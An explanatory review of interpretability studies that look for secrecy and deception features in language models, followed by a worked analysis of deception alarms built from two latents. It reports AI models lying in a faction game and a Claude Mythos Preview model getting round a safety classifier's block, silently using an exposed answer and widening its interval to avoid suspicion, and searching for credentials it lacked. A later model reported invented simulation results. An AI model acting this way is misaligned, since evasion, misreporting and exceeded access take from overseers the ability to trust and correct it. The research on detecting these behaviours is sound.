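They built attribution graphs with transcoders, started from words such as "hidden", and followed the connections through features related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature if steering it could flip the model's behaviour. This gave a list of 112 features, or 108 if each combination of layer and index number is counted once. For example, the list includes one layer 8 feature three times, as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality".

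The ten most frequent features each appeared in 55 to 95 of the 100 graphs. Lim and colleagues mapped the connections between them, keeping only those that occurred in at least 30 per cent of prompts. "Obscuring information", in layer 23, and "secrets/confidentiality", in layer 8, each fed into six features in the group, while the other eight fed into 0.5 on average.

For negative steering, the researchers subtracted five times a feature's original activation, and for positive steering they added the same amount. They compared the two central features with all 28 pairs that can be made from the other eight:

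| Features steered | Withheld words revealed under negative steering | Revealed words withheld under positive steering |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 21% |
| The two central features | 100% | 17.3% |
| Control pairs, on average | 45.8% | 3.7% |

The central pair reproduced most of the effect of all ten features, so the features are not equally important. Lim and colleagues report *p* < 0.001 for both comparisons with the control pairs. If the central pair ranked first among the 29 pairs, the *p*-value would be about 0.03, so the evidence is weaker than *p* < 0.001 suggests. The control pairs also came from the same list of secrecy features. Subtracting five times an activation leaves it at minus four times its original value, which could disturb the model. Pairs of unrelated features would have shown how much of the effect came from this disturbance.

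Positive steering did not always increase concealment. With all ten features amplified, the model revealed the word on half of the prompts where it had previously withheld it. Perhaps amplifying features for secrecy also makes the secret itself more prominent.

Some evidence supports treating the two central features as one concept. Their labels are similar, and they appeared in 95 and 86 of the 100 graphs, so they appeared together in at least 81. But every prompt contained a secret, so two features with quite different roles could have appeared together just as often.

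The connections fit a group of cooperating features better. A feature in layer 8 could detect that the prompt describes something as secret, and one in layer 23 could help produce a reply that leaves the word out. "Negation and inability", another of the ten features, could help produce a phrase such as "I can't share that". These would be steps in one process, like "Texas" and "say Austin" in the question about Dallas.

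Steering each central feature alone would help show whether the two act in sequence or can compensate for each other. Lim and colleagues don't report results for steering either central feature alone, or for steering one central feature together with a non-central one.

It is also doubtful that the group represents deception. Only two of the 112 labels contain the word "deception", while 29 are just "secret". A model that openly declines to reveal a password misleads nobody, but it would still count as deceptive in this experiment. It would help to compare replies in which the model openly declines to reveal the secret word, denies that there is one, and gives a false one. If the ten features fire equally on all three, they probably track secrecy.

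### Do "deception" features fire during lies?

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features that already had deception labels. They adapted a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players ask which side it is on. The model would probably lose if it told the truth. All 38 models in the main version lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

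In a Gemma 2 model, latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering more than 100 deception-related latents up and down never stopped the model from lying about its faction, but suppressing a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

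The inactive latents may respond to text about deception, such as a story of betrayal, rather than to the model's own lies. A more specific latent might also have absorbed the cases where the model itself lies. Steering latents one at a time can miss redundant ones. The game's prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win. Bluffing in such a game is a form of role play, which the model may represent differently from lying to a user.

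DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. Across 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of latent activity separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused. But the latents that differed most concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. They could have distinguished trades from refusals without representing deception.

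A latent that tracks instructions can also be mistaken for one that represents deception. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes a few SAE latents whose activity depends strongly on whether the prompt calls for truthful or deceptive answers. One in a middle layer was active almost only under truthful instructions. These latents might represent the instruction itself, in which case they would not fire when a model lied without being told to.

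Developers of larger models have begun to use deception-related features in safety assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring training transcripts with SAE latents for concepts such as strategic manipulation. Anthropic flagged transcripts with unusually high activations, then removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. This step was needed because the latents also fired when the model itself was not being deceptive.

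In one case, a safety classifier had blocked the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting in a script, so the model planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it later. Latents for secrecy, evasion and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these. A second tool's written descriptions of the activations suggested that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, but not a judgement that doing so was wrong. This reading is plausible but not certain, because the second tool's descriptions can contain false details.

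In another case, the model's database search accidentally exposed the answer to its task. The model used the answer without disclosing this and widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, but latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active when it used the answer and widened the interval. The latents helped distinguish the accidental exposure from the concealment that followed.

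Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses finer categories, distinguishing between suppressing an important caveat, knowingly making something up, and representing an action as wrong while describing it as routine. These categories come from written descriptions of activations, not SAE latents. In one example, the model could not run code but reported the results of a simulation, and the descriptions indicated that it represented those results as invented. The same model was more willing than several of its predecessors to assert things it had recognised as false in its reasoning, such as that the moon landing was fake, when a system prompt steered it that way. A single "deception" score would combine all of these behaviours.

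### An alarm with two features

In an invented example, a researcher tests two latents, A and B, on 100 deceptive replies and 1,000 honest ones:

| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A fires | 60 | 10 |
| B fires | 50 | 12 |
| Both fire | 30 | 2 |
| At least one fires | 80 | 20 |

An alarm that sounds when either latent A or latent B fires catches 80 of the deceptive replies, with 20 false alarms. An alarm that requires both to fire catches only 30, with 2 false alarms. An analyst who merges A and B therefore still has to decide whether the merged unit fires when either latent does or only when both do.

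Over all 1,100 replies, A and B have a phi coefficient of 0.45, mostly because both latents fire more often on deceptive replies. Among the 100 deceptive replies, A fires on 60, B on 50, and both on 30, which is exactly the overlap we would expect if they fired independently (60 × 50 / 100 = 30). Within that group, knowing that A fired gives no information about B. The overall correlation is therefore not a good reason to merge them, and they are useful as two separate signals.

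The better alarm also depends on how common deception is. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive and the latents fire at the same rates as before. Among a million replies, the "either" alarm would catch 800 of the 1,000 deceptive ones but raise 19,980 false alarms, so about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Requiring both latents to fire would catch 300 and raise 1,998 false alarms, so about 13 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A developer with enough reviewers to check the alarms might prefer the "either" alarm, while one that automatically blocks flagged replies might prefer to require both.

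### Absent, reduced or responsible

A developer who watches only A would miss 40 of the 100 deceptive replies. B fires on 20 of those, and neither latent fires on the other 20. When neither fires, the developer can claim only that these two signals were absent. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most of the latents with the obvious labels were inactive while the model lied, so a broader claim could be misleading.

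Claims that training reduced deception are vulnerable to the same mistake. Suppose A tracks false statements and B tracks withheld information, and the developer tests another 100 deceptive replies after further training:

| Latents firing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 75 |
| Both | 30 | 15 |
| At least one | 80 | 80 |

All 100 replies are deceptive in both tests, but deception seems to have fallen by two-thirds if the developer treats A as the deception feature, and by half if both latents must fire. Counting replies on which either latent fires avoids this error but hides that the model now withholds information more often and states fewer falsehoods. Here the developer needs to report A and B separately.

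Training can also change how well a detector works. Ying and colleagues tested probes for factual and other ordinary kinds of truth on sycophantic lies. In Llama 70B, the AUROC was 0.74 for the base model and 0.62 for the chat model. If such a probe raises fewer alarms after chat training, it may therefore have become worse at detecting these lies. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training, so a feature may not play the same role before and after.

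Kapelko repeatedly ablated up to 50 SAE latents associated with deception in DistilGPT-2, a very small and old model, and trained the model further on deceptive statements after each ablation. The deception score fell after each ablation but recovered during training, with no lasting decline over ten cycles. The score measured latent activity, not how often the model gave false answers, and training on deceptive text made a recovery likely. Kapelko didn't ablate random latents for comparison, so we also can't tell how specific the initial drop was to those latents.

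A developer has to intervene on a deception feature before claiming that it *caused* an action, and wrongly merging it with another feature can reverse the conclusion. In one transcript, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it lacked, and a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic found that suppressing this latent reduced the searching, because the model stuck to ordinary methods. But amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused.

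Suppose an analyst merged that latent with one that helps a model conceal its actions. Amplifying the merged unit might promote concealment through one latent and refusal through the other. If the effects cancelled out, the analyst would wrongly conclude that neither latent had influenced the action. Steering each latent separately could reveal the two effects, provided the analyst recorded whether the model concealed the action, refused, or chose another method.
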